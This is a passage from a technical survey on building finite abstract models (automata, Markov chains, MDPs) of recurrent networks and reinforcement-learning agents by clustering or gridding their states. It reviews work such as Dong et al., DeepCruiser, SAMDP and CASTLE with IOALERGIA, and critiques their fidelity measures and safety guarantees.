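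In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) divide the range of each neuron into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ cells for N neurons. They then feed strings to the network, record which cell each symbol leads to, and merge redundant states with a standard minimisation algorithm. The method assumes that training sorts the latent states into well-separated clusters that behave like the states of an automaton. Omlin and Giles present this as a hypothesis and support it with plots of a four-neuron network whose latent states visibly clump together. They add that the clusters tend to be better separated in networks that classify new strings well.

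For a randomly generated ten-state grammar, Giles and colleagues recovered the correct automaton from one network with q = 2 and from another with q = 2, 3 and 4. Other values of q gave different and usually very large automata. The networks mislabelled a small share, usually under 1%, of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the correct automaton mislabelled none.

That result is good for recovering the grammar but a problem for verifying the network, because a check of the automaton would find no errors even though the network may make several hundred. The mismatch also grows with string length. Omlin and Giles trained eight-neuron networks on 1,000 strings, and the networks mislabelled 0.84% of the strings of up to 15 symbols but 4.6% of random 100-symbol strings. They attribute the increase to the network's internal copy of the automaton, which becomes less stable as the string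 gets longer.

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, tested the assumption on about 500 regular languages for which they knew the smallest correct automaton. They trained a network on each language, then trained a second classifier to predict the automaton's current state from the network's latent state. This classifier was not very accurate, it did worse on larger automata, and nonlinear versions were no better than linear ones. Merging a few of the automaton's states into "superstates" improved accuracy more than merging states at random. In one example, the network represented two of six states as one, because the same pattern of symbols could follow both.

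The assumption therefore holds only in a weaker form, even for tasks defined by a finite automaton. Michalenko and colleagues could also use the correct states as training labels, which a clustering algorithm does not have. For a world model of a robot arm, there is usually no finite automaton to recover.

### When one symbol leads to two clusters

*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes two ways of building the transitions, breadth-first search and sampling. Omlin and Giles use breadth-first search. The first latent vector to reach a cell represents the whole cell, and the search does not continue from vectors that arrive later. Each cell therefore has a single successor for each symbol by construction, even if other vectors in the cell would have moved to a different one.

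Sampling runs many strings through the network and records every transition. It can reveal that the same symbol leads from one cluster to two different clusters, which a deterministic automaton does not allow. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020), the common repair is to count the transitions and keep only the most frequent one.

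A trained recurrent classifier is deterministic, since the latent state and the next symbol determine the next latent state. If a cluster has two successors for the same symbol, it must therefore contain vectors that behave differently. The two successors result from aggregation error, and the repair removes the evidence of that error.

Suppose the symbol "a" occurs 100 times in cluster 1, leading to cluster 2 in 60 cases and to cluster 3 in 40. The repaired automaton always moves to cluster 2, as it would if the split were 99 to 1. If no other transition leads to cluster 3, the automaton can never reach it. Errors also build up over time. If the most frequent transition is right nine times out of ten and mistakes are independent, the automaton follows the correct clusters for ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

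Keeping the frequencies 0.6 and 0.4 preserves the rarer transition and, as in the corridor, the long-run share of time in each cluster, but it does not make the model accurate for individual latent states. Each vector always leads to one cluster, so the total variation distance between its true distribution and the counted frequencies is 0.4 for vectors in the majority and 0.6 for those in the minority. For the repaired automaton, the distances are 0 and 1. Its maximum distance is larger, but its average over the 100 visits is slightly smaller, at 0.40 against 0.48. Probabilities are therefore better for questions about what can happen and how often, but not necessarily for predicting the next cluster.

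Some extractors account for probabilities. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici apply a variant of one such extractor, CrySSMEx, to a network trained on a language prediction task. The name refers to substochastic machines, in which the outgoing probabilities of a state may sum to less than 1.

### A probabilistic automaton from clustered latent states

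Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, combined k-means with transition probabilities, a method close to the one now used on world models. They trained 20 networks, one LSTM and one GRU (two common recurrent designs) on each of ten datasets. Each network had a latent vector of 512 numbers. Seven datasets came from the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages, and an eighth contained strings with balanced and unbalanced parentheses. The other two contained film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB, which the networks classified as positive or negative.

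They ran the training texts through each network, clustered the latent vectors, and replaced each text with its sequence of clusters, followed by the network's task label. With two clusters, a short positive review became 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, P. A state-merging algorithm then learned a probabilistic automaton from these sequences. The automaton's probabilities for the next cluster do not depend on the input word, so it is in effect a Markov chain.

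The algorithm can represent one cluster by several states if what happens next depends on how the network got there. This addresses the main fault of the corridor model, where the chance of leaving cluster A depended on the time already spent in it. The resulting model is larger. For the GRU networks, two clusters gave 5 states on every dataset, but ten clusters gave 13 states for the parentheses dataset, 48 for Rotten Tomatoes and 1,505 for IMDB.

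To label a new text, Dong and colleagues run it through the network, convert the latent states to a sequence of clusters, and follow that sequence through the automaton. Probabilistic model checking then gives the probability of reaching each label from the state where the sequence ends. For the review above, the probabilities were 0.8463 for "positive" and 0.1537 for "negative", so the automaton's label is "positive".

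Their main measure is fidelity, the share of test inputs that the automaton and the network label the same way. It differs from accuracy, which compares the automaton's label with the correct one. They varied the number of clusters and compared their automata with those from a method that uses one state per cluster and keeps only the most frequent transitions.

| Test data | Fidelity of the probabilistic automaton | Fidelity with only the most frequent transitions |
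|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars, average | 94% | 64% |
| Balanced parentheses | 85% | 55% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 89% | 64% |
| IMDB | 96% | 62% |

The difference of about 30 percentage points is large, but the two methods differ in more than the probabilities. The probabilistic automaton can also split a cluster into several states, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from that.

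Dong and colleagues also compared their method with one that learns a deterministic automaton by querying the network. On the artificial datasets, that method's fidelity was 3.4 percentage points higher on average. On both sets of reviews, it failed to finish within 400 seconds because it has to consider every word in a vocabulary of more than 20,000. Clustering doesn't have to do this, since it only uses the sequences that occur in the data.

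The procedure starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the automaton reaches the fidelity the user asked for. Adding clusters generally raised fidelity, but sometimes lowered it on IMDB.

### What fidelity leaves untested

A fidelity of 96% is limited evidence for the finite model, because in this test the network supplies the correct cluster after every word and the automaton only has to turn the end of that sequence into a label. Dong and colleagues note that the automaton predicts from the network's trace and not from the text. Answering a reachability query is harder, because the finite model has to predict every later cluster from its own transition probabilities.

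The two tests can give very different results in the corridor. Suppose a classifier's label is the agent's current cluster, A or B. A finite model that receives the true cluster at every step will always give the same label, so its fidelity is 100%. But the same model gives a probability of 0.488 for reaching B from cell 1 within three steps, when the true probability is 0.

Fidelity also depends only on which label is more probable, so an automaton that gives "positive" a probability of 0.51 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99. But whether a requirement such as "at most 0.01" is met depends on the size of the probability.

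High fidelity can be easy to reach. The fifth Tomita grammar accepts strings in which the number of 0s and the number of 1s are both even. The LSTM for this grammar was right on only 74.5% of the test strings, while the extracted automaton agreed with the LSTM on 99.3%. The test strings had lengths 1, 4, 7, ..., 28. Among random strings spread evenly over these lengths, a quarter are valid, so a network that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. The LSTM may have learned to do little more than reject everything, in which case a model that always rejects would also have nearly perfect fidelity. Fidelity is much more informative when reported next to the score of a model that always gives the network's most common label.

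Dong and colleagues used the probabilities themselves to detect adversarial texts. These are texts that someone has altered slightly, for example by replacing important words with synonyms, so that the network mislabels them. Such changes usually push a text just across the border between two labels. Dong and colleagues therefore divided the automaton's probability of the network's label by its probability of the other label for each text, and they treated a low ratio as a sign that the text was adversarial.

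They tested this on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial reviews from each dataset. They measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a random ordinary review has a higher ratio than a random adversarial one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Rotten Tomatoes, the AUC rose from 0.57–0.68 with two clusters to about 0.85 with ten. On IMDB, it rose from 0.70–0.77 with two clusters to about 0.93 with eight.

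The probabilities evidently contain useful information about the network. But Dong and colleagues found no clear relation between the AUC and the automaton's fidelity, so choosing the number of clusters by fidelity may not give the most useful probabilities. The AUC is also limited because it depends only on the order of the ratios, so it would not change if every ratio were ten times too high.

### Counting transitions on a grid

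Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) built their finite model from intervals instead of clusters. They applied *DeepCruiser*, their tool for testing speech recognition, to version 0.3.0 of Mozilla's DeepSpeech, an LSTM network with a latent vector of 2,048 numbers. They used principal component analysis to reduce each vector to three numbers and divided each of the three ranges into m equal intervals to form a grid of cells. They grouped the inputs in the same way. For each cell and group of inputs, they counted how often the network moved to each other cell. This gives an MDP in which the groups of inputs serve as actions, and the estimated probabilities are the same ratios N(c, a, c′)/N(c, a) as in the clustering procedure.

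| Intervals per direction | Possible cells | Cells visited | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 55% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 41% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 32% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 26% |

Du and colleagues used the model to measure how many of the network's known states and transitions a set of test recordings exercises, and to generate new recordings that exercise more of them. They did not use it to compute reachability probabilities.

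They write that the abstract model "over-approximates the observed traces". In verification, an over-approximation includes every behaviour of the original system and possibly others. If the over-approximation cannot reach an unsafe state, neither can the original system, so the word suggests a safety guarantee.

The claim is correct for the observed traces. Suppose the network passes through cells A, B and C in one recording, and through D, B and E in another. The model contains both paths, and also A–B–E and D–B–C, which appear in no recording. But if some latent vector in B leads to a cell F and no recording contains that transition, the model omits it. A model checker could then report that F is unreachable even though the network can reach it.

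Covering the observed traces is thus much weaker than covering all traces, and DeepCruiser's design reflects this. It defines a "corner-case region" of cells that the training data never visited, and one measure tracks how far the test recordings reach into that region. Du and colleagues built the model from only a random 20% of the training data because their computing resources were limited.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a missing transition provides. They collected about 90 billion numbers, or some 44 million latent vectors of 2,048 numbers each. That averages nearly 80,000 vectors per visited cell on the coarsest grid, but only about 167 on the finest, before dividing them among the inputs. If a transition never occurs in 167 independent visits, the data rule out only probabilities above about 1.8%, with 95% confidence. Successive vectors from the same recording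 are not independent, so the real evidence is weaker.

### Clusters compared with grids

*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Dividing the range of each of the 512 numbers in Dong and colleagues' latent vectors into two intervals would give 2⁵¹² cells, or about 10¹⁵⁴. The model includes only visited cells, but with so many available, few vectors would share one. Marzouk reports that grids worked well for simple networks and small automata, and that this exponential growth is unavoidable for LSTMs and GRUs.

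Du and colleagues keep the number of cells manageable by discarding all but three directions. But the maximum distance between two vectors in the same cell is then known only along those three directions, and they may be far apart in the others. With k-means, the user sets the number of abstract states, whatever the dimension. Marzouk describes a common rule for automata, which is to choose a large number of clusters and let the minimisation algorithm merge the redundant ones.

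Grids and clusters also treat unseen vectors differently. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool for debugging recurrent text classifiers. It builds on DeepStellar, a 2019 system from the DeepCruiser team that also uses intervals, but replaces the intervals with a Gaussian mixture model for two reasons. The number of interval states grows exponentially, which makes a diagram unreadable, and a new latent vector can fall outside every interval, so the model has no state for it.

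A Gaussian mixture or k-means always assigns a new vector to some cluster. This is convenient for a diagram but risky in a safety check, because a vector unlike anything in the data inherits the transition probabilities of its cluster. When a grid has no state for a vector, that at least shows that the data contain nothing comparable. A Gaussian mixture can give a similar warning because it also assigns a probability density to each vector. An analyst could send vectors with a very low density to a separate abstract state labelled unsafe.

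Wang and colleagues used 40 states for each network in their user study, a number they chose by experiment to balance accuracy against the effort of reading the diagram. On test data, the 40-state abstract model made the same prediction as the network in 99% of cases when detecting toxic comments, 97% when detecting insincere questions, and 85% when sorting news into four topics. Agreement is easier to reach when one answer dominates, and about 92% of the training comments in the toxicity task belonged to one class.

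## Atari agents: clustering the activations of a deep Q-network

Unlike a text classifier, an agent partly determines its next input through its actions. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, studied agents that play Atari video games. They clustered the agents' latent states, counted the transitions between clusters, and called the result a Semi-Aggregated MDP, or SAMDP. Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of every available action from the last few screens of a game. A DQN has no world model and isn't trained to predict the next screen, so its latent states need to contain only what helps to estimate values.

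The SAMDP was meant to explain trained agents to people, not to verify them. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) had already interpreted DQN agents by mapping their latent states and inspecting the maps by hand. A reviewer for ICML, which published the paper, objected that this was still largely manual and that related game states could be spread over several clusters with unclear boundaries. The SAMDP was intended to automate the analysis.

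### From game screens to clusters

Baram and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states for each of three games, Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, while the trained agent played with 5% random exploration. For each state they stored the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer. They reduced these to 50 numbers by principal component analysis and then to two by t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map. They used the network's value estimate as a third coordinate. All transitions come from the real game, so the only errors are from counting and aggregation, not from a world model.

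The t-SNE algorithm computes how strongly each point counts as a neighbour of every other point, then arranges the points on a map so that these neighbourhoods stay roughly the same. The maps tend to show compact, well-separated groups, which are easy to cluster. However, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the groups may be much less distinct in the original data. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the output of t-SNE unchanged. If squared distances are 1 within groups and 100 between them, adding 10,000 to each makes the distances about 100.0 and 100.5, but the map still shows the same separate groups. The output may change if principal component analysis is applied first, as Baram and colleagues did, but Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps this way from data with very different degrees of separation.

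They also found that t-SNE can hide outliers, which matters more for safety. In a sample of 5,050 points from financial data, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent points with the others, while principal component analysis separated most of them from the rest. t-SNE could likewise place a rare and dangerous game state among ordinary ones before k-means runs.

Ordinary k-means ignores the order in which the states occurred. Baram and colleagues therefore changed the assignment step so that a state joins the cluster whose centroid has the smallest total squared distance to a window of states, from w steps before it to w steps after. For example, suppose the states have a single coordinate, the centroids are at 0 and 10, and a game passes through 0, 1, 6, 1, 0. On its own, the 6 is closer to 10. With w = 1, the window is 1, 6, 1, and the squared distances add up to 1 + 36 + 1 = 38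 for the centroid at 0 and 81 + 16 + 81 = 178 for the one at 10, so the 6 joins the cluster at 0.

This makes the sequence of clusters smoother, but it can erase a brief excursion into a dangerous situation. Because the assignment depends on the next w states, two visits to the same latent state can also end up in different clusters. This matters for model checking because the error bounds for the corridor assumed that each latent state belongs to one cluster.

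### Transitions as skills

The "semi" in the name comes from semi-Markov decision processes, in which one choice can last several steps. In an SAMDP, these choices are skills. A skill starts when the agent enters cluster i and ends when it reaches a different cluster j. If this takes k steps, its reward is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ, and the value of what follows is multiplied by γᵏ. Baram and colleagues estimated the skills' lengths, rewards and transition probabilities from the recorded games.

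Each skill has only one possible destination by definition, so the model represents all uncertainty about the next cluster as the agent's random choice between skills, even when the agent has no such choice. In a hypothetical Breakout cluster, the paddle can still reach the ball on only 70% of visits, and the counts give 0.7 for "ball returned" and 0.3 for "ball lost". If a model checker treated these as two available skills, it would always select "ball returned" when computing `Pmin=?` for losing the ball, and would report 0 instead of the true minimum of 0.3.

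It is therefore safer to read an SAMDP as a Markov chain with rewards that describes one policy. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) explicitly restrict their model in this way in *Visualizing Dynamics*, a workshop paper on the same method.

Even this chain is more random than the game. Baram and colleagues assume that the game and the agent are deterministic apart from the 5% exploration, so each game state should nearly always have the same successor. They give two reasons why the policy can still look random after clustering. First, the effects of exploration build up over a long skill, and a 20-step skill has a 64% chance of including at least one exploratory move. Second, a cluster may contain several real states that lead to different places. Baram and colleagues do not claim that the resulting model is Markovian.

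When counting transitions, they also ignored visits to a cluster that lasted fewer than a set number of steps, and they dropped every transition with a probability below 0.1. This cutoff makes the diagram readable, since no cluster can have more than ten outgoing arrows, but it also produces some of the sparsity that they interpret as a sign that the clusters are well located in time.

The cutoff is a serious problem for a safety check. If a cluster leads to a failure on 8% of visits, the finite model contains no path from that cluster to the failure. Over ten independent visits, the real probability of failing at least once is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.57. An analyst who needed a smaller model could send the dropped probability to an extra state labelled unsafe, which would overstate the risk instead of hiding it.

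The diagrams did serve their original purpose. In the Breakout model of Ben Zrihem and colleagues, one cluster had a single main transition, and the average of its screens showed the agent carving a tunnel through the left side of the wall, a good strategy because the ball can then bounce around above the bricks. Two other clusters had more successors and confusing average screens. A confusing average screen is a useful sign that a cluster may combine situations that develop differently.

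### Choosing one clustering out of 77

Baram and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows from w = 1 to 7, which gives 77 combinations. They chose this range because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simplistic. They then used four criteria to select among the candidates.

| Criterion | What it measures | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Relative difference between the network's values, averaged by cluster, and the finite model's values | Small |
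| Inertia | Sum of squared distances to the centroids, the k-means objective W | Small |
| Intensity factor | Transitions that stay in a cluster compared with those that leave it | Large |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about the next cluster, weighted by cluster size | Small |

The entropy is −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, where |Cᵢ| is the number of states in cluster i. It is zero if every cluster has only one successor.

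They ranked the 77 candidates on each of four criteria and chose the one whose worst rank was best. This method always selects a candidate, even if all 77 are poor. Among the candidates, larger windows gave simpler transitions but more spread-out clusters.

The intensity factor and the entropy can even be better for a less accurate model. In the ten-cell corridor, an agent makes four moves inside its cluster for each move out of it, and the entropy is 0.50 per state. With 1,000 cells in two clusters, it makes 499 moves inside for each move out, and the entropy falls to 0.014. Both scores are much better with 1,000 cells, even though ε, the largest total variation distance within a cluster, is greater. They improve because the agent moves between clusters less often, which makes the model easy to read without making it correct.

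The approach draws on *Model Selection in Markovian Processes* (Hallak, Di-Castro and Mannor, 2013), which gives criteria for choosing between state spaces that a domain expert has constructed. The paper proves that these criteria are weakly consistent, which roughly means that the chance of selecting the right candidate approaches 1 as the data grow. But *Abstraction Selection in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that such results assume at least one candidate is perfect, and there is no reason to expect that any of the 77 clusterings is.

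Baram and colleagues also compared the chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none of these scored better on any criterion. This shows that the clusters are not arbitrary, but random clusters are a weak baseline. With 20 random clusters of equal size, the next state is about equally likely to fall into any of them, so the entropy per state is close to its maximum of log 20, or 3.0. Almost any grouping that keeps successive screens together would do better. Clusters based only on the time since the start of the game, or only on the value estimate, would have been a stronger baseline.

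### What the agreement in values shows

The value error is the criterion closest to a test of the finite model's predictions. It is defined as

‖v_DQN − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v_DQN‖

where v_DQN lists the average of the network's value estimates in each cluster, and v_SAMDP lists the values computed from the finite model. Baram and colleagues report a high correlation between the two and take it as a clear sign that the model fits the data.

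Part of this agreement comes from the clustering itself, because the value estimate was one of its three coordinates. The team scaled the coordinates to equal variance, so value made up a third of the total variance that k-means is designed to reduce, and states in the same cluster tend to have similar value estimates. The earlier bound δ/(1 − γ) gives some reason to group states by value, but it applies to true values, which may differ from the network's estimates.

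van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found that DQN substantially overestimates values in some Atari games. The cause is that DQN learns from the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be one that is too high. Their remedy, Double DQN, reduces the problem, but according to Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, overestimation persists there too. A finite model could therefore match the network's values well and still be wrong about the returns that the agent obtains. The comparison is not entirely circular, because the finite model's rewards and transitions come from recorded games. The discounted returns in those same games would have been a more independent reference.

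Even if the value error were measured against the true values, a small error would not show that the finite model's reachability probabilities are accurate. In the ten-cell corridor, the value error is only 0.14, because it compares cluster averages, yet the finite model gets the reachability probabilities badly wrong. States with equal values can also carry very different risks. For example, a certain reward of 10 has the same value as an even chance of getting 20 or losing the game with nothing.

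There is also a sign error in the published formula for the finite model's values, which appears as

v = (I + γᵏP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix, P the transition matrix and r the vector of rewards. The value of a cluster should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, v = r + γᵏPv. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γᵏP)v = r, so the formula needs a minus sign. With the plus sign, the corridor's values would be −0.06 for A and 0.59 for B instead of 3.91 and 6.09, and a negative value is impossible when no reward is negative. Ben Zrihem and colleagues print the same plus sign. It is probably a misprint, since the values it produces would hardly match the network's so well, but anyone reproducing the method should use the minus.

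Skills also differ in length, so each transition should have its own discount factor γᵏ, where k is the number of steps it takes. Using a skill's average length for k is not quite right. For example, if a skill takes 1 step half the time and 99 steps otherwise, with γ = 0.99, the average discount is 0.68, but the discount for the average length of 50 steps is 0.61.

For each cluster, Baram and colleagues also computed the best next cluster according to the finite model, and checked whether games in which the agent moved there more often had higher scores. For most clusters the correlation was positive. This supports the model's ranking of the clusters but does not show that choosing those transitions would improve the score. In the Breakout example, games with more "ball returned" transitions would score higher simply because the ball was more often within reach.

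### The hand-over experiment

The most informative test used new games and their actual scores. Its premise was that an agent should hand control to a human when it is likely to do badly. Baram and colleagues estimated one transition matrix, T⁺, from the highest-scoring games and another, T⁻, from the lowest-scoring ones. They then followed the agent through new games and compared the probability of its sequence of clusters under each matrix. When the sequence was more probable under T⁻, they pressed what they called the eject button.

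For example, suppose an agent moves from cluster 1 to clusters 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under T⁺, and 0.4 and 0.6 under T⁻. If it leaves cluster 1 three times, going once to cluster 2 and twice to cluster 3, the probability of those moves is 0.8 · 0.2² = 0.032 under T⁺ and 0.4 · 0.6² = 0.144 under T⁻. The game now looks more like the bad ones, so the agent would hand over control.

| Game | Average score, all games | Average score, games not ejected | Difference |
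|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

These are averages over 60 games. No human took over when the button was pressed. The experiment ended those games and left them out of the second average, so the percentages measure how well the model identifies bad games, not how much a human would have improved them. For instance, if the model had ejected half of the Breakout games, that half would have averaged 186 points when played to the end, against 400 for the rest.

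The result is still evidence that transitions between clusters contain information about performance, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. The difference in Pacman is only 11 points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. As with the adversarial texts of Dong and colleagues, the test compares two probabilities and does not require either to be accurate. The experiment did not include a simpler warning rule, such as ejecting any game with a low score after a fixed number of steps, which might also have raised the average.

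## Control tasks: CASTLE and the PRISM model checker

*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents CASTLE, a system that builds finite models for a model checker, whereas Baram and colleagues built theirs for people to read. CASTLE clusters recorded states with k-means and learns an MDP from the sequences of clusters. The model checker, PRISM, then computes the policy most likely to complete the task, and CASTLE runs that policy in the environment.

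CASTLE clusters the states that the environment reports, such as the position and velocity of a car, rather than the latent states of a neural network. It first reduces the reported states to fewer dimensions where necessary. CASTLE has no world model, so world-model error cannot arise. The clustering is also easier, because each reported state contains between two and eight numbers, while the Atari agents' hidden layer had 512.

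The four tasks are standard benchmarks. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. In Cartpole, a moving cart must keep a pole upright. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that must swing up to a target height, and Lunar Lander is a rocket that must land in a marked area.

### From episodes to labelled traces

CASTLE works as follows.

1. Run an already trained agent for 2,500 episodes and record every state and action.
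2. Reduce the states to fewer dimensions if there are many, and rescale them.
3. Run k-means with 128 to 512 clusters, depending on the task.
4. Label the first state of each episode "init" and every later state with its cluster. Add "goal" to the last state of a successful episode and "bad" to the last state of a failed one.
5. Learn an MDP from the labelled traces with an algorithm called IOALERGIA.
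6. Let PRISM compute the policy with the highest probability of reaching "goal".
7. Run this policy for 50 episodes, add them to the data, and return to step 5.

Tappler and colleagues use the agent's actions to choose the reduction in step 2. One option is linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate states in which the agent acted differently. The other is for an analyst to propose a few features by hand and train small decision trees to predict the agent's action from them. The features count as sufficient if these trees predict about as well as trees that use the full state.

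This test checks predictions of the agent's actions, but not of what happens next. If a driving agent behaves the same way on ice and on dry road, its actions can be predicted without knowing about the ice, so the reduction may discard that information even though it determines whether the car skids.

The "bad" label also covers running out of time, which happens after 200 steps in Mountain Car, but the clusters don't record how many steps have passed. Unless IOALERGIA separates early visits from late ones, a timeout becomes a random event in the finite model. Suppose one transition in 200 leads to "bad" from every cluster. A policy that always reaches the goal in 150 steps would then have a 53% chance of failing in the model, even though it never fails in the environment.

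### How IOALERGIA splits a cluster

The basic clustering procedure creates one abstract state per cluster. IOALERGIA can split a cluster into several states according to the history that led to it, as can the older state-merging algorithm that Dong and colleagues applied to text classifiers. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, identifies that older algorithm as ALERGIA. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012) developed IOALERGIA by adding actions to ALERGIA in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*.

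IOALERGIA first arranges all traces in a tree, in which traces with the same beginning share a path. The tree below is an invented example for 200 episodes with a single action, "go". The number in brackets at each node is how many episodes pass through it.

```
init ── go → c1 (100) ── go → c3 (100) ── go → goal (90) or bad (10)
   └─── go → c2 (100) ── go → c3 (100) ── go → goal (30) or bad (70)
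```

Cluster 3 occurs at two nodes. Plain counting would combine them and give a success probability of 120/200 = 0.6, which is wrong for both histories. IOALERGIA instead tests whether the two nodes could be the same state. They must have the same label, and for each action and next label, the two observed frequencies must satisfy

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε))

where n₁ and n₂ count how often the action occurred at each node, and f₁ and f₂ count how often that label followed. The parameter ε controls how readily the test separates nodes, and Tappler and colleagues set it to 0.005. With 100 visits each, the right-hand side is 0.35. The frequencies 0.9 and 0.3 differ by 0.6, so cluster 3 becomes two abstract states, and PRISM can choose a different action in each.

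If the second frequency were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the difference would be 0.3 and the nodes would pass this test. The algorithm repeats the test on all pairs of corresponding successors, and if they pass too, it merges the nodes and adds their counts. The success probability would then be 0.75 for both histories. Merging a node with one of its ancestors creates a loop, which turns a tree of finite episodes into a model that can run indefinitely.

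IOALERGIA would find all ten cells of the corridor if every rollout started in cell 1 and was long enough, because the number of steps since the last change of cluster identifies the cell. Muškardin reports that when the algorithm was applied repeatedly to Mountain Car, 16 clusters typically became 28 to 52 states. Some of the increase comes from the labels, because states labeled "cluster 15" can never merge with states labeled "cluster 15, goal".

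The test handles rare events poorly, however, because it merges nodes unless there is enough data to tell them apart. With ten visits to each node, the right-hand side is 1.09. Two frequencies can differ by at most 1, so the nodes pass the test even if one always leads to the goal and the other always to failure. A dangerous history that occurs only a few times in the data will therefore tend to be merged with a more common one.

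IOALERGIA also cannot separate situations whose histories look the same. Mao and colleagues tested it on simulated slot machines whose exact probabilities they knew. The player chooses which of three reels to spin, and the label shows the visible symbols and the number of spins. For an ordinary machine with four spins, about 23,000 recorded games were enough to recover the correct number of states, 437. They then added a second "bar" symbol to the middle reel that looked the same as the first but changed the odds on the other reels. The true model had 510 states, but IOALERGIA still found 437.

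The largest and smallest probabilities of winning each prize, computed from the start of the game, remained accurate, but some probabilities from later in the game did not. With bars on the first two reels, the chance of a third bar is 0.30 for one kind of middle bar and 0.05 for the other. Mao and colleagues compare the 0.30 with the learned models' results, which lie between 0.03 and 0.07. Averaging over the two kinds would produce roughly these values. If the first reel shows a bar when the middle one spins, the unfavourable kind is nine times as likely as the favourable one, so the average is 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.30 = 0.075. As in the corridor, the model's averages are accurate even though it is wrong about a particular hidden situation.

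As the data grow, the maximum and minimum probabilities of any linear temporal logic property, computed on the model IOALERGIA learns, converge to the true ones with probability 1. For this result, Mao and colleagues assume that the data come from a finite MDP in which the current state, the action and the next label always determine the next state, and that every action keeps being tried. A clustered continuous system generally violates the first assumption, since one cluster contains infinitely many states that may behave differently. Muškardin adds that there are no guarantees for finite data, and that abstraction tends to enlarge the learned model because the algorithm has to add states to represent uncertainty about the true state.

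### Running the policy with a belief

PRISM's policy assigns one action to each abstract state, so using it requires identifying the environment's current abstract state. The cluster alone does not identify that state if IOALERGIA has split the cluster into several states. The environment may also enter a cluster that has zero probability under the model at that point. CASTLE therefore tracks a belief, a probability distribution over abstract states.

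Suppose the belief is 0.6 for state s1, where the policy goes left, and 0.4 for s2, where it goes right. CASTLE picks "left" with probability 0.6. Say that it does so, and that in the finite model, "left" can lead from s1 to s3 or s4, and from s2 only to s5. States s3 and s5 belong to a cluster whose centroid is close to the newly observed state, and s4 belongs to one that is far away. CASTLE converts the distances into weights, say 0.9 for the close cluster and 0.2 for the distant one, and multiplies each by the previous belief:

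- s3: 0.6 · 0.9 = 0.54
- s4: 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12
- s5: 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36

It keeps the most probable states, at most four in the experiments, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The new belief is 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35.

Tappler and colleagues deliberately leave the learned transition probabilities out of this calculation, so that the update depends only on what the environment did. The finite model supplies only the list of possible successors. This makes the controller robust to wrong probabilities, but it also means the controller is not quite the policy that PRISM evaluated. PRISM's policy has access to the exact abstract state and always takes the same action there, while the controller estimates the state and picks an action at random according to that estimate.

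### Results on four tasks

The table shows averages over five runs of the whole procedure. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Task | Reduction | Clusters | States in the final model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | None | 128 | 213 | Reward 195 ± 18 |
| Mountain Car | None | 256 | 363 | Reward −136 ± 28 |
| Acrobot | Hand-made features | 256 | 472 | Goal reached in 42% of episodes within 100 steps, 82% within 130 |
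| Acrobot | Discriminant analysis | 256 | 482 | 4% within 100 steps, 35% within 130 |
| Lunar Lander | Hand-made features | 512 | 1,122 | 81% landed |
| Lunar Lander | Discriminant analysis | 512 | 1,100 | 35% landed |

A Cartpole reward of 195 means the pole stayed up for 195 steps, which is the usual threshold for solving the task. In Mountain Car, the agent that supplied the recorded episodes scored −110 ± 19, so the policy from the finite model was somewhat slower. Some loss was likely, because PRISM maximises the probability of reaching the goal, regardless of how long it takes. In Lunar Lander, the policy based on hand-made features scored higher than two of three deep reinforcement learning agents and came close to the third.

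Clustering keeps the learned MDPs small. Almost every recorded state is unique, so without clustering they would have had between 210,000 and 560,000 states.

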